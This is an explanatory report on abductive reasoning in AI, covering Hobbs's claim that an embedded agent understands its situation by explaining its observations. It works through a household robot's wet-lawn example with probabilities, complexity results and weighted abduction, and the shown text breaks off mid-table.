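# How an embedded agent understands its situation by explaining its observations

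## The claim that an agent understands its situation by explaining what it perceives

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and acts. It receives only fragments of what is going on, such as sensor readings or the words of a sentence. According to one long-standing account, the agent understands its situation by explaining these fragments. It looks for a state of affairs that would account for what it has perceived, and takes that to be its situation. Reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it is called abduction.

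Jerry Hobbs, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International, built programs that interpret text. In *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, an essay on conversation, he wrote that an intelligent agent is embedded in the world and must understand its current situation at each instant, which it does by finding an explanation for what it perceives. His handbook chapter *Abduction in Natural Language Understanding* repeats the passage almost word for word. His publication list includes a talk with nearly the same title as the essay, given at a NATO workshop in April 1993, and dates the chapter to 2004, so he kept the wording for about a decade.

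### Three claims in one passage

The passage contains three claims, and a reader can accept one of them while doubting another.

1. To understand a situation is to find an explanation for what one perceives in it.
2. The explanation must show why all the observations together form one coherent situation.
3. The best explanation of other agents' observable actions is usually that they are steps in a plan.

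The first claim is about what understanding is. A machine could detect a wet lawn, store the reading and cancel the mowing without any hypothesis about where the water came from. On Hobbs's account, it would have registered the lawn but not understood the situation. The earlier *Translation by Abduction* (Hobbs and Kameyama, 1990) makes a more cautious claim, that abduction describes much of the way people interpret the world. The word "much" allows for perception that needs no explaining, which the later wording does not.

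Relevance theory, an account of communication that Sperber and Wilson published in 1986, treats explanation as secondary. It holds that people try to learn as much as they can by combining what they hear with what they know to reach a large set of new conclusions. Hobbs answers that the two theories call for nearly the same processing, because a specific hypothesis implies everything that the general observation implies, and more. An agent that knows the lawn is wet can conclude that the grass is slippery. If it hypothesizes that it rained in the night, it can also conclude that the street is wet and the water butt is full. These extra conclusions depend on the hypothesis, so they may be wrong if it is. Hobbs thinks that explaining one's environment is the more compelling purpose, though this is a judgement rather than a result.

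*The Structure of the Inquiry and the Book*, Hobbs's outline for a book on discourse, gives two successive versions of how agents understand their environment. In the first, they look for the best explanation of the "observables" in it. In the second, which is broader, they look for the best explanation of why the environment is coherent. An agent could satisfy the first version with unrelated explanations for the wet grass and the wet street, but the demand for coherence rules that out as a general method. In a text, Hobbs finds coherence mostly in relations of cause, similarity, or figure and ground between the situations that neighbouring passages describe. His general account of abduction also has a rule that applies to a perceived scene, which is that it is reasonable to favour one assumption that explains two things over a separate assumption for each.

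Hobbs wants an explanation of the complete set of observables at each instant. Taken literally, this is very demanding, because a camera delivers far more detail than any agent could use. He also says that almost all commonsense knowledge should carry a warning about "my limited access to the facts and my limited resources for reasoning". It seems fairest to read the demand as an ideal that a working agent approaches while ignoring most of its sensor data.

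The claim about other agents requires no new kind of reasoning. Hobbs regards them as "planning mechanisms", systems that have goals and choose actions to reach them, and he predicts that the best explanation of an agent's action is "most likely" a plan. He needs the qualification because people also do things they didn't plan, such as slipping or sneezing. An observer cannot inspect another agent's plan, but can combine the action it causes with background knowledge to form a belief about the plan. Only this belief can play a direct part in the observer's interpretation.

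Hobbs gives no experimental evidence for any of this. He offers it as the broadest way of looking at the matter, then applies it to sentences. In the 2004 chapter, he admits that he assumed whichever rules of world knowledge suited each example and did not precisely define the measure for choosing among competing interpretations. These gaps matter for the first claim because an agent with the wrong rules, or no good way to rank its hypotheses, can explain an observation and still misunderstand its situation.

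### A robot finds a wet lawn

A household robot finds the lawn wet one morning. The robot is the agent, and its environment is the garden, the weather and the people next door. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* notes that an agent's environment may well include other agents. The textbook uses "world" for the agent and its environment together. An observation is sensor data that the robot's explanation must account for, in this case a moisture reading. The robot's background theory is the set of general rules it already accepts and uses to connect hypotheses with observations, such as that rain wets lawns and a sprinkler wets the grass within its reach. Its world model is its internal account of what exists, how those things behave and what state they are in now.

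Four hypotheses would account for the reading:

- It rained in the night.
- The sprinkler ran.
- A neighbour watered the lawn, and had a reason to.
- The robot itself left the hose on the evening before.

*Abduction As Belief Revision* (Boutilier and Becher, 1993) starts from the common requirement that an explanation, together with the background theory, should entail the observation. It argues that this is too strict, because few explanations hold without exception. The paper uses the old example of wet grass, with rain and a sprinkler as the competing explanations. It also seeks a way to rule out implausible explanations, such as a tanker truck exploding in front of the house, even though they would account for the wet grass.

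The rule "if it rains, the lawn gets wet" can take part in three kinds of inference, and Hobbs introduces abduction by comparing them:

- Deduction: the robot knows that it rained, applies the rule and concludes that the lawn is wet.
- Induction: over many mornings the robot finds rain and wet grass together, and concludes that the rule holds.
- Abduction: the robot finds the lawn wet, knows the rule and concludes that it rained.

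Hobbs and Kameyama describe the ingredients of abduction as observational evidence, a general law and a hidden, specific cause. Unlike deduction, abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If the robot infers rain from a wet lawn and the rule that rain wets lawns, it can be wrong because the sprinkler may have run instead. It has only assumed the rain, and it may have to withdraw the assumption when it learns more.

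To choose between the rain and sprinkler hypotheses, the robot can compare them using probability theory. The prior is how probable a hypothesis is before the observation. The likelihood is how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is after the observation. Bayes's rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one. SNN's *A Brief Introduction into Bayesian Networks*, a tutorial on probabilistic models, applies the rule to this same choice between rain and a sprinkler.

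Suppose that out of 100 mornings, 20 follow a rainy night, 10 follow a night when the sprinkler ran, and none follow a night with both. The prior of rain is then 0.2 and that of the sprinkler is 0.1. The lawn is wet on 18 of the 20 mornings after rain, a likelihood of 0.9. The sprinkler has a weak pump, so the lawn is wet on only 6 of the 10 mornings after it ran, a likelihood of 0.6. On the remaining 70 mornings, the lawn is wet once, from some other cause. That makes 25 wet mornings. When the robot finds the lawn wet, the posterior of rain is therefore 18 out of 25, or 72 percent. The posterior of the sprinkler is 24 percent, and that of other causes is 4 percent.

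The robot now checks whether the neighbour's lawn is wet too. This second lawn comes from a University of Washington lecture slide, *Watson's Grass is also Wet*, in which Holmes has a wet lawn and a sprinkler, and his neighbour Watson's lawn is also wet. Rain would wet both lawns, whereas Holmes's sprinkler would wet only his own. Suppose the neighbour's lawn is wet on nine mornings in ten after rain and on one in ten otherwise, whether or not the robot's own lawn is wet. If the neighbour's lawn is wet, the posterior probability of rain rises to about 96 percent. If it is dry, the probability of rain drops to about 22 percent and that of the sprinkler rises to about 67 percent, so the sprinkler becomes the more likely explanation, although the robot's wet lawn alone favoured rain. This is a small example of what Hobbs means by explaining the observations together.

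The rain and sprinkler cases therefore test the first two claims, that finding a cause amounts to understanding and that the cause has to fit everything else in view. The neighbour case tests the claim about plans. Water from a neighbour's can explains the moisture as well as rain does, but it leaves the neighbour's behaviour unexplained. The robot needs a further hypothesis, perhaps that the owners are away and asked for the favour. In the hose case, the robot is trying to explain a wet lawn that its own action caused, a difficulty that Hobbs's wording does not address. This case tests whether all three claims still hold when the explainer is among the causes.

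### Two meanings of "embedded"

Hobbs's agent is "embedded in the world", and the word "embedded" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In robotics and much of AI, an embedded agent is one that has a place in some world and deals with it directly. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) defines embedded agents as computer systems that sense and act on their environments, tracking complex changing conditions and pursuing goals. Brown University's *Matsushita prototype robot vacuum* reproduces a passage from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, in which he calls a robot situated if it is embedded in the world and deals through its sensors with "the here and now", not with abstract descriptions. Hobbs's agent differs in that it reasons with rules in formal logic, but both writers describe an agent that is surrounded by events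 and has to respond to them. Hobbs's passage does not depend on the agent's size or what it is made of.

Agent foundations is the study of what agents are and how they could reason well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a paper in this field, uses two characters to explain why it is hard for an agent to understand an environment that contains it. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to understand. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Many standard theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei, including AIXI, an ideal agent that takes itself to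 be outside its environment. In this report, "embedded agent" means an agent like Emmy.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise Emmy's predicament in *The World Is Bigger!*. One of their example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, so a finite patch of cells can run an agent. The rest of the grid is the agent's environment, and it always has more capacity than the patch, however large the patch grows. Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of well-defined input and output channels as a feature of embedded agents, but Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent can have such channels. If outside influences reach the agent's internal state only through its input cells, the agent has proper observations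 and actions, and can see only part of its world. An agent can therefore have well-defined inputs, as Hobbs's account seems to presuppose, and still be too small to model its world in full.

The household robot is embedded in both senses, and the hose example shows why the second matters to its world model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a world model might capture. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, such as what happens to the lawn if the hose stays on. A model of the agent predicts actions from observations, such as when this robot tends to leave the hose on. A joint model predicts the sequence of actions and observations that this robot and this garden produce together. An environment model takes the robot's actions as inputs, so it can trace the water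 back to the hose but cannot explain why the robot left it running.

These models can differ enormously in size. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. At each step, the agent either holds the state fixed or resets it by a fair coin toss, and receives a noisy reading. A model that covers every possible course of action needs infinitely many states, because the agent might hold for any length of time, and longer runs of readings keep producing new degrees of confidence about the hidden value. If the agent's fixed routine never holds more than twice before resetting, a joint model needs only finitely many. However, this smaller model covers only what the agent actually does, so a robot with such a model could predict its ordinary mornings well but have no basis for working out how the lawn would have looked if it had turned the hose off.

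## What abduction is and how it differs from Bayesian updating

Bayes's rule gives the robot in the garden a probability for rain, for the sprinkler and for every other candidate cause of the wet lawn. In abduction, the robot instead adopts one hypothesis as its explanation. Philosophers disagree about how much commitment this involves, and computer scientists have formalized abduction as several mathematical problems, some far harder to solve than others.

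### From suspicion to acceptance

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction". In FromThePage's *MS 475-476* (1903), the manuscript of a lecture, he recalls that the idea came to him from the syllogism, as the step from the general rule and the conclusion back to the particular case. Peirce's best-known schema, which Igor Douven discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, has a looser form:

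1. The agent observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For the robot, C is the wet lawn and A might be rain in the night.

On another manuscript page on the archive site FromThePage, Peirce writes that a phenomenon we expected strengthens our habits of thought but teaches us nothing new, while a surprising one upsets those habits and makes us want an idea that ties it to our earlier experience. On this account, a robot that recorded the rain as it fell has nothing to abduce in the morning. Hobbs's agent, by contrast, must explain everything it perceives, surprising or not.

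The schema's conclusion is weak. Hobbs quotes Peirce's remark that pure abduction never justifies accepting a hypothesis except "as an interrogation", and his view that the choice of which hypothesis to entertain is a question of economy. To test its hypothesis, the robot then deduces that if it rained, the street should be wet too, and goes to look. Peirce calls this last step induction, and the hypothesis is judged only at this step.

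Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot do this, because A already appears in the second line. Somebody must have thought of rain before the inference could begin. Frankfurt then considered reading the schema as a filter for picking out the hypotheses worth testing from those that have already come to mind. He rejected this reading too, arguing that infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact. "It rained and a cat crossed the lawn" accounts for the wet grass as well as rain does, and each added cat gives another such hypothesis. Douven answers that making a fact a matter of course may take more than accounting for it. A hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so a filter that requires a satisfactory explanation might let only a few hypotheses through.

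Douven finds no notion of a best explanation in Peirce's writings on abduction. That notion belongs to the later sense of the word, which the philosophers Gilbert Harman (1965) and Peter Lipton (1991) did much to establish under the name "inference to the best explanation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule, which is to infer that whichever candidate explanation best explains the evidence is true. "Best" usually refers to virtues such as simplicity, generality and fit with established theories. Many philosophers find the rule too strong and would infer only that the best explanation is probably or approximately true. The computer scientists John and Susan Josephson use a version of this kind, in which H is probably true if it explains the data and no other hypothesis explains them as well. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman,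 Clancey and Mueller, 2020) sets this version beside Peirce's. Peirce's schema gives the robot a reason to check the street, while the Josephsons' version lets it conclude that its explanation is probably true. Whether explanatory virtues are a sign of truth is a separate dispute.

Producing hypotheses and choosing among them are separate tasks, and an agent can fail at either. If a pipe has burst, a robot that considers only rain and the sprinkler will miss the true cause however well it chooses between them, while a robot that considers all three may still choose badly. The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, includes both tasks in abduction, as do Hoffman and colleagues. Their reconstruction of Peirce's view has five stages: noticing something surprising, generating possible explanations, judging how plausible each is, settling on one, and extending it to new cases,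 where it may turn out to be wrong.

### Three formal versions

The logical version of abduction starts with a background theory T, an observation O and a list of statements that the agent may assume. An explanation is a set E of statements from the list such that T and E together entail O and do not contradict each other. Most writers add that E must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of E would also explain O.

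Suppose T contains the rules that rain wets the lawn and that running the sprinkler does too. Then {rain} and {sprinkler} are both explanations of a wet lawn, and {rain, sprinkler} fails only because it is not minimal. Now add to T the rule that running the sprinkler drains the tank, and the fact that the tank is full. The assumption that the sprinkler ran now contradicts T, so only {rain} is left. The definition has to exclude contradictions because contradictory statements entail everything, including a wet lawn. It does not rank the explanations that satisfy it, so an agent with several of them needs some further preference.

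The set-covering version replaces the rules with a list, for each possible cause, of the findings it would account for. The task is to find the smallest set of causes that accounts for all the findings. Bylander, Allemang and colleagues (1991), in *The Computational Complexity of Abduction*, illustrate a more general model of this kind with five abstract hypotheses and four findings. Their pattern fits a morning on which the robot finds the lawn, the patio and the shed floor wet, and the water butt empty:

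| Possible cause | Findings it accounts for | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dew | Wet lawn | Highest |
| Sprinkler | Wet lawn, wet patio | Second |
| Dripping gutter | Wet patio, wet shed floor | Third |
| Someone emptied the butt on the patio | Wet patio, empty butt | Fourth |
| The butt leaked into the shed | Wet shed floor, empty butt | Lowest |

The smallest set is the sprinkler and the leak. Dew, the gutter and the emptied butt also cover all four findings, and the robot cannot drop any of the three without leaving something unexplained. This second set is larger, but it avoids the least plausible cause. Bylander and colleagues rank explanations by a rule favouring fewer causes and more plausible ones. When these criteria conflict, as they do here, neither set ranks above the other and both count as best.

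The probabilistic version uses a model with a variable for everything that may or may not be the case, such as whether it rained. Once the agent has observed the values of some variables, O, it looks for the most probable assignment of values to all the rest, which is the w that maximises P(w | O). Since P(O) is the same for every w, the agent can compare the products P(w) × P(O | w). The computer scientist Judea Pearl formulated abduction this way, and the most probable assignment is called the "most probable explanation".

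The most probable assignment can contain more than an explanation needs. Bylander and colleagues point out that a variable may be "true" in that assignment simply because it usually is true. If the street lamp is on most nights, the most probable account of the wet lawn includes a lit street lamp, even though the lamp has nothing to do with the water.

In all three versions, the agent begins with a fixed set of possible causes. It may combine them in new ways, but it cannot answer that a pipe burst if burst pipes are not in the set. The formal work therefore describes how to select among explanations, and Frankfurt's objection applies to it as much as to Peirce's schema.

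### The wet lawn in numbers

Suppose rain has a prior probability of 0.2, the sprinkler has a prior of 0.1, and the two are independent. Both can now happen on the same night, unlike in the earlier tally of 100 mornings. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 after either one alone, 0.99 after both and 0.01 after neither. Rain without the sprinkler has a prior of 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18, and the priors for the other combinations follow in the same way.

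| What happened | Prior | Chance of wet grass | Product | Probability given wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain alone | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.1620 | 0.62 |
| Sprinkler alone | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.0720 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.261, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The most probable explanation is rain alone. An abductive robot reports only that row. A Bayesian robot keeps all four rows, and can add up those in which it rained to get a probability of about 0.70 for rain. It can do the same for the sprinkler and get 0.35.

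The difference shows when the robot learns from the sprinkler's log that the sprinkler ran. Only two rows are still possible, "sprinkler alone" and "both", so the probability of rain falls from 0.70 to 0.0198 / 0.0918, or about 0.22, which is close to its prior of 0.2. The sprinkler alone would have wet the grass nine times in ten, so the wet grass hardly supports rain any more. This effect is called explaining away: rain and the sprinkler don't influence each other, but once the robot knows the grass is wet, evidence for one cause weakens the case for the other. If the log had shown that the sprinkler stayed off, the probability of rain would have risen to about 0.96.

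The abductive robot can also change its mind, but it has to search again. The log contradicts its old explanation, rain without the sprinkler, and the best remaining row is the sprinkler alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example without numbers. Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible quarrel, and now someone has seen them jogging together. The best explanation is that they made up, until one learns that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle.

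The logical version handles the sprinkler's log more crudely. Once T includes the fact that the sprinkler ran, T alone entails the wet lawn, so the minimal explanation is the empty set and the robot has no reason to assume rain. The logic cannot express the remaining 22 percent chance that it rained.

### What the best explanation leaves out

Keeping only the winner can mislead the robot even when it has found the right winner. Suppose that it has narrowed the possibilities to three:

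- It rained (A), with probability 0.4.
- The neighbour came into the garden (B) and used a watering can (C), with probability 0.3.
- The neighbour came into the garden (B) and used the hose (D), with probability 0.3.

The robot has kept the best explanation, rain, which does not involve the neighbour. But the probability that the neighbour was in the garden is 0.6. If the robot's next task is to check whether someone left the gate open, it should act on that probability.

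The result also depends on how finely the robot divides its hypotheses. If it had never distinguished the can from the hose, "the neighbour watered the lawn" would have been the more probable explanation, by 0.6 to 0.4, even though the garden is the same. More detail also makes every complete explanation less probable. If an agent must answer 20 independent yes-or-no questions, and the likelier answer to each is 90 percent probable, the most probable complete set of answers is right about 12 percent of the time. An agent that aims to explain the complete set of observables, as Hobbs asks, will therefore usually hold a best explanation that is partly false.

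How much this loss matters depends on what the agent does with its explanation. On Peirce's view, the robot only suspects rain, and may soon return to the other candidates after checking whether the street is wet. The loss is more serious if the robot accepts rain and discards the rest. But keeping every possibility takes much more memory. With 30 possible causes, a table like the one above would have more than a billion rows, whereas a single explanation is a list of 30 yes-or-no answers. Pearl's belief networks avoid writing out the table by recording only which variables directly influence which, but the calculation is still hard in general. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that even deciding whether a variable in such a network has a nonzero probability of being true is NP-complete.

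### How hard it is to find an explanation

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Bylander and colleagues treat NP-hard problems as intractable. They also assume that the agent can quickly work out what a set of causes would explain and how plausible that set is, so any difficulty they find comes from the number of possible combinations of causes.

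If each cause accounts for its own findings regardless of the others, the robot can easily find some explanation. It starts with all the causes, goes through them once and drops each one if the rest still explain every finding. None of the causes that remain is redundant. The same procedure works when causes can explain more together than separately, as when two small leaks fill a bucket that neither would fill alone.

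Two ordinary features of the world make even this first step NP-hard. One is incompatibility, where two causes cannot both be present. Bylander and colleagues prove this by translating a standard logic puzzle, in which one must set switches to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, into an abduction problem. Each switch becomes a pair of incompatible causes and each condition becomes a finding, so anyone who could always find an explanation quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly. Finding an explanation is hard because the right choice within one pair depends on the choices in all the others. The other feature is cancellation, where one cause undoes the effect of another. For example, one disease can raise the acidity of the blood while a second lowers it, so a patient with both may have a normal reading.

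Finding a best explanation is NP-hard even without these complications. If all causes are equally plausible, the best explanation is the smallest set of causes that covers all the observations, and finding that set is a classic NP-hard problem. The one exception is when no two causes are equally plausible. The robot can then run the same procedure from the least plausible cause upwards, and it will end with an explanation that no other beats under the ranking rule. In the garden it drops the leak, keeps the emptied butt and the gutter, drops the sprinkler and keeps the dew, so it returns three causes and misses the equally good pair. Finding out whether another equally good explanation exists is NP-complete. In Pearl's version, the most probable explanation is hard to find even when the priors all differ.

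| Type of problem | Finding some explanation | Finding a best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causes add up, all differ in plausibility | Tractable | Tractable under the ranking rule, NP-hard for the most probable explanation |
| Causes add up, some equally plausible | Tractable | NP-hard |
| Some causes are incompatible | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Some causes cancel each other | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The logical version is harder still. *Compilability of Abduction* gives an informal reason: there may be many candidate explanations, and verifying just one requires checking both entailment and consistency. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob settled the main cases in 1995. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) reports their proof that deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, this problem is as hard for a machine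 that can answer every NP question instantly as an NP-complete problem is for an ordinary machine. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) adds that it is about equally hard to decide whether a given statement belongs to every explanation, in which case the robot could rely on it without choosing among them.

Simpler rules help only partly. If T contains only Horn rules, which have the form "if all of these hold, then that holds" or "these cannot all hold together", a program can make deductions quickly, but deciding whether an explanation exists is still NP-complete. Nordh and Zanuttini (2005), in *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard*, looked for languages that make the problem tractable. In the version they studied, and assuming that some NP problems are intractable, only one kind of language does. It can state that two things always go together or never do, but it cannot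 express a one-way link such as "rain wets the lawn". A related analysis, *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable*, attributes the difficulty to languages that can express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses, and a robot's knowledge of its garden will normally include both.

These results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that always succeeds, but some cases can still be easy, such as the morning with four rows. Bylander and colleagues describe a working program, RED, that identifies antibodies in a patient's blood from how the serum reacts with test cells. It considers about 60 antibody subtypes, some of them incompatible and many equally plausible, so its task belongs to an intractable class. It still usually succeeds, because the evidence eliminates most antibodies before the program combines any, and few patients have more than a handful. Sixty candidates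 allow about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, but only about 36,000 of these contain three antibodies or fewer. In rare cases, RED chooses a long list of individually plausible antibodies where experts prefer a shorter list of less plausible ones.

An agent that must understand its situation "at each instant" needs the same kind of help. Knowledge that eliminates candidate explanations makes its task easier, but knowledge of further conflicts and cancellations can make it harder. Without such help, Bylander and colleagues recommend accepting a good enough explanation, even if it leaves some data unexplained. This would mean giving up Hobbs's demand that the agent explain the complete set of observables.

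People may often skip the search. Hoffman and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's work on experts who grasp a situation and a suitable response at once, without weighing alternatives. They also cite Peirce's remark that a hypothesis can come "like a flash". An agent that works this way can keep up with events, but it has no grounds for calling its hypothesis the best because it hasn't compared it with any others.

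## How a program finds the cheapest explanation

The logical version of abduction can list explanations but cannot rank them. In the late 1980s Mark Stickel, a computer scientist at SRI International, addressed this by assigning a number, called the assumption cost, to every statement that a program assumes without proof. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total cost. Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1988) used this method, which they called weighted abduction, to interpret texts in *Interpretation as Abduction*, and developed it at length in a 1993 article with the same title, as part of an SRI project called TACITUS.

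### Pricing an assumption

The program explains its observations by trying to prove them from its existing knowledge. When the proof has a gap, the program fills it with an assumption, and each assumption adds a penalty to the explanation.

1. It gives each observation a cost, which is the price of simply assuming the observation and so leaving it unexplained.
2. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the observation, and works backwards to the rule's premises.
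3. Each premise has a weight in that rule. The program multiplies the cost of the conclusion by this weight to get the cost of assuming the premise.
4. Premises that it can prove from existing knowledge are free. It either assumes the others or explains them in turn with further rules.
5. If the same assumption turns up in two places, the program merges the two and pays once, at the lower price.
6. It adds up the costs of each proof and keeps the cheapest.

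Suppose that leaving the wet lawn unexplained costs the household robot 10. One of its rules derives a wet lawn from two premises, that the sprinkler was on and that the tank held water. Each premise has a weight of 0.6, so assuming it costs 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot knows neither premise, it would have to assume both at a total cost of 12, which is more than 10, so it leaves the lawn unexplained. If it already knows that the tank held water, it only has to assume that the sprinkler was on, at a cost of 6, so it chooses the sprinkler explanation.

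The weights in this rule add up to 1.2. Blythe, Hobbs and colleagues explain in *Implementing Weighted Abduction in Markov Logic* (2011) that a total above 1 discourages the program from using a rule unless it can prove some of the premises, while a total below 1 encourages it to use the rule even without that proof. With a weight of 1.2 at every step, the cost rises as the program speculates further back, so that assuming a cause of the wet lawn costs 12, a cause of that cause 14.4, and the next one back 17.28.

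Stickel (1991), in *A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations In Natural-Language Interpretation*, argues that language calls for "least specific" abduction, unlike older applications such as diagnosis. Assuming a fever doesn't help a doctor diagnose its cause, but a listener can often accept a remark without explaining it further.

The starting costs can also reflect how much it matters to explain something. Blythe and colleagues compare "The smart man is tall" with "The tall man is smart". The listener knows two men, an educated one named John and a big one named Bill. In this example, educated people are smart and big people are tall. In the first sentence, "smart" should pick out someone the listener can identify, while "tall" is news about him. If assuming "smart" costs 20 and assuming "tall" costs 5, the program can prove that John is smart and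 assume that he is tall, for a total of 5. Choosing Bill would mean assuming that he is smart, which costs 20. In the second sentence the costs are swapped, so the program chooses Bill, even though the probability of a man being smart or tall hasn't changed.

### How merging makes coherence computable

Suppose the lawn and the street are both wet, and leaving either unexplained costs 10. Rain would explain each, with a weight of 1.2. If the robot considered only the lawn, it would leave it unexplained, because assuming rain would cost 10 × 1.2 = 12. Leaving both unexplained costs 20, but assuming rain still costs 12, because the robot needs to assume it only once. If the shed roof is wet too, leaving all three unexplained costs 30, and assuming rain still costs 12.

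This makes computable Hobbs's second claim, that an explanation must show why the observations form one coherent situation. The program needs no definition of coherence or separate test for it, because a shared cause lowers the total. But this method only favors coherent explanations, while Hobbs requires them. If rain had a weight of 2.1 in both rules, assuming rain would add 21 to the total, and the robot would treat the wet lawn and the wet street as a coincidence.

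One of Blythe and colleagues' test sentences, "The plane taxied to the terminal", shows the same effect in language. All three main words are ambiguous. A plane may be an aircraft or a tool for smoothing wood, "taxied" may mean moved along the ground as an aircraft or rode in a cab, and a terminal may belong to an airport or a computer. Suppose that leaving each word unexplained has a cost of 10, and that the weights in every rule add up to 1.2, split equally among its premises. Suppose also that the program has rules that explain the presence of aircraft and of an airport terminal by assuming an airport.

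| Reading | What the program assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Words left unexplained | Plane 10, taxiing 10, terminal 10 | 30 |
| Tool, cab ride, computer | Wood plane 12, person 6, cab ride 6, computer terminal 12 | 36 |
| Aircraft on the ground | Aircraft 6, movement on the ground 6, terminal 10 | 22 |
| Aircraft at an airport | Airport 7.2, movement on the ground 6 | 13.2 |

The second reading has a high cost because its assumptions have nothing in common, and it is contradictory because a wood plane is not a person. In the third, "plane" and "taxied" both require an aircraft, so the program assumes the aircraft once, at a cost of 6 rather than 12. In the fourth, one airport explains both the aircraft and the terminal. The program resolves all three ambiguities together, without a special procedure for ambiguous words.

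Merging can also produce false coherence. In *Deep Natural Language Understanding of News Text*, Shree, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that their program merged different things just because they shared a property. For example, if a text mentions a dog and a cat, an unconstrained program can make fewer assumptions by treating them as one animal. Shree, Liu and colleagues virtually eliminated the problem with two kinds of constraint. One lists properties that nothing can have together, such as being a dog and being a cat. The other lists relations that nothing can have to itself, such as "part of". The program therefore needs information about which things cannot be the same, as well as about what causes what.

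### Rules that have exceptions

Boutilier and Becher objected to the logical definition because nobody can list every exception to a rule. Rain does not wet a lawn under a tarpaulin, for example. Hobbs deals with this by giving each rule of thumb an et cetera condition that stands for everything the rule leaves out. "Birds fly" becomes "if x is a bird and the et cetera condition holds for x, then x flies". No rule has this condition as its conclusion, so the program can't prove it and can only assume it. The cost of assuming it is low if the rule is reliable and high if it isn't.

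The condition applies to one individual at a time. If the program has a rule that penguins don't fly and learns that the bird Tweety is a penguin, assuming the condition for Tweety would lead to a contradiction. The program can still assume it for a sparrow. This approach is based on the computer scientist John McCarthy's proposal to write such rules with the premise that x is "not abnormal" and then assume as little abnormality as possible.

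Andrew Gordon, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, replaced the costs with probabilities. In Etcetera Abduction, which Gordon introduced in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (2016), the probability of an et cetera condition is the probability that the rule's conclusion is true when its other premises are. If rain wets the lawn nine times in ten, the condition in that rule has a probability of 0.9. If an et cetera condition is a rule's only premise, it has the prior probability of the conclusion, such as 0.2 for rain. Every finished explanation consists only of et cetera conditions, and the program ranks explanations by the product of these conditions' probabilities. The explanation that rain wet the lawn has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

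Gordon justifies this by saying that the condition is true exactly when the other premises and the conclusion are all true. Taken literally, that would give the condition in the rain rule a probability of 0.18, and multiplying by 0.2 again would count the rain twice. The calculation works if the condition instead has a probability of 0.9 whether or not it rained.

*Example 8* (2022), a tutorial for Gordon's program, checks the method against Bayes's rule. In a population of 1,000 people, 400 have an infection. A test detects every infection but also comes out positive for 5 percent of healthy people, so 430 people test positive in all. The program finds three explanations of a positive result:

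- The person has the infection and the test detected it: 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40.
- The person is healthy and the test was wrong: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.
- Positive results simply happen: 0.43.

Dividing the first product by 0.43 gives 93 percent, the same result as Bayes's rule. But the third explanation ranks highest, even though it explains nothing. This always happens with a single observation if the probabilities are consistent. A hypothesis that entails the observation can't be more probable than the observation, because the observation is true whenever the hypothesis is.

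This is a problem for Hobbs's first claim, that understanding a situation means finding an explanation for it. A robot that ranks explanations this way will never explain a wet lawn if that is its only observation, however obvious the cause. To find the cause, it has to exclude the third kind of answer and compare the rest.

### From costs to probabilities

Adding costs and multiplying probabilities can come to the same thing. If the cost of an assumption is the negative logarithm of its probability, a sum of costs is the negative logarithm of the product:

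−log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = (−log p₁) + (−log p₂) + … + (−log pₙ)

If the cost of each assumption is the negative logarithm of its probability, the cheapest set of assumptions is also the most probable, provided the assumptions are independent. In base 10, an assumption with a probability of 0.01 costs 2, and one with a probability of 0.001 costs 3.

*Example 5* (2017), another tutorial for Gordon's program, illustrates this with someone who lies in bed and hears 20 ticks. The probability of a tick for no particular reason is 0.01, the probability that a clock is present is 0.001, and the probability that a clock produces any given tick is 0.9.

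| Ticks heard | Cost with no clock | Cost with one clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.05 |
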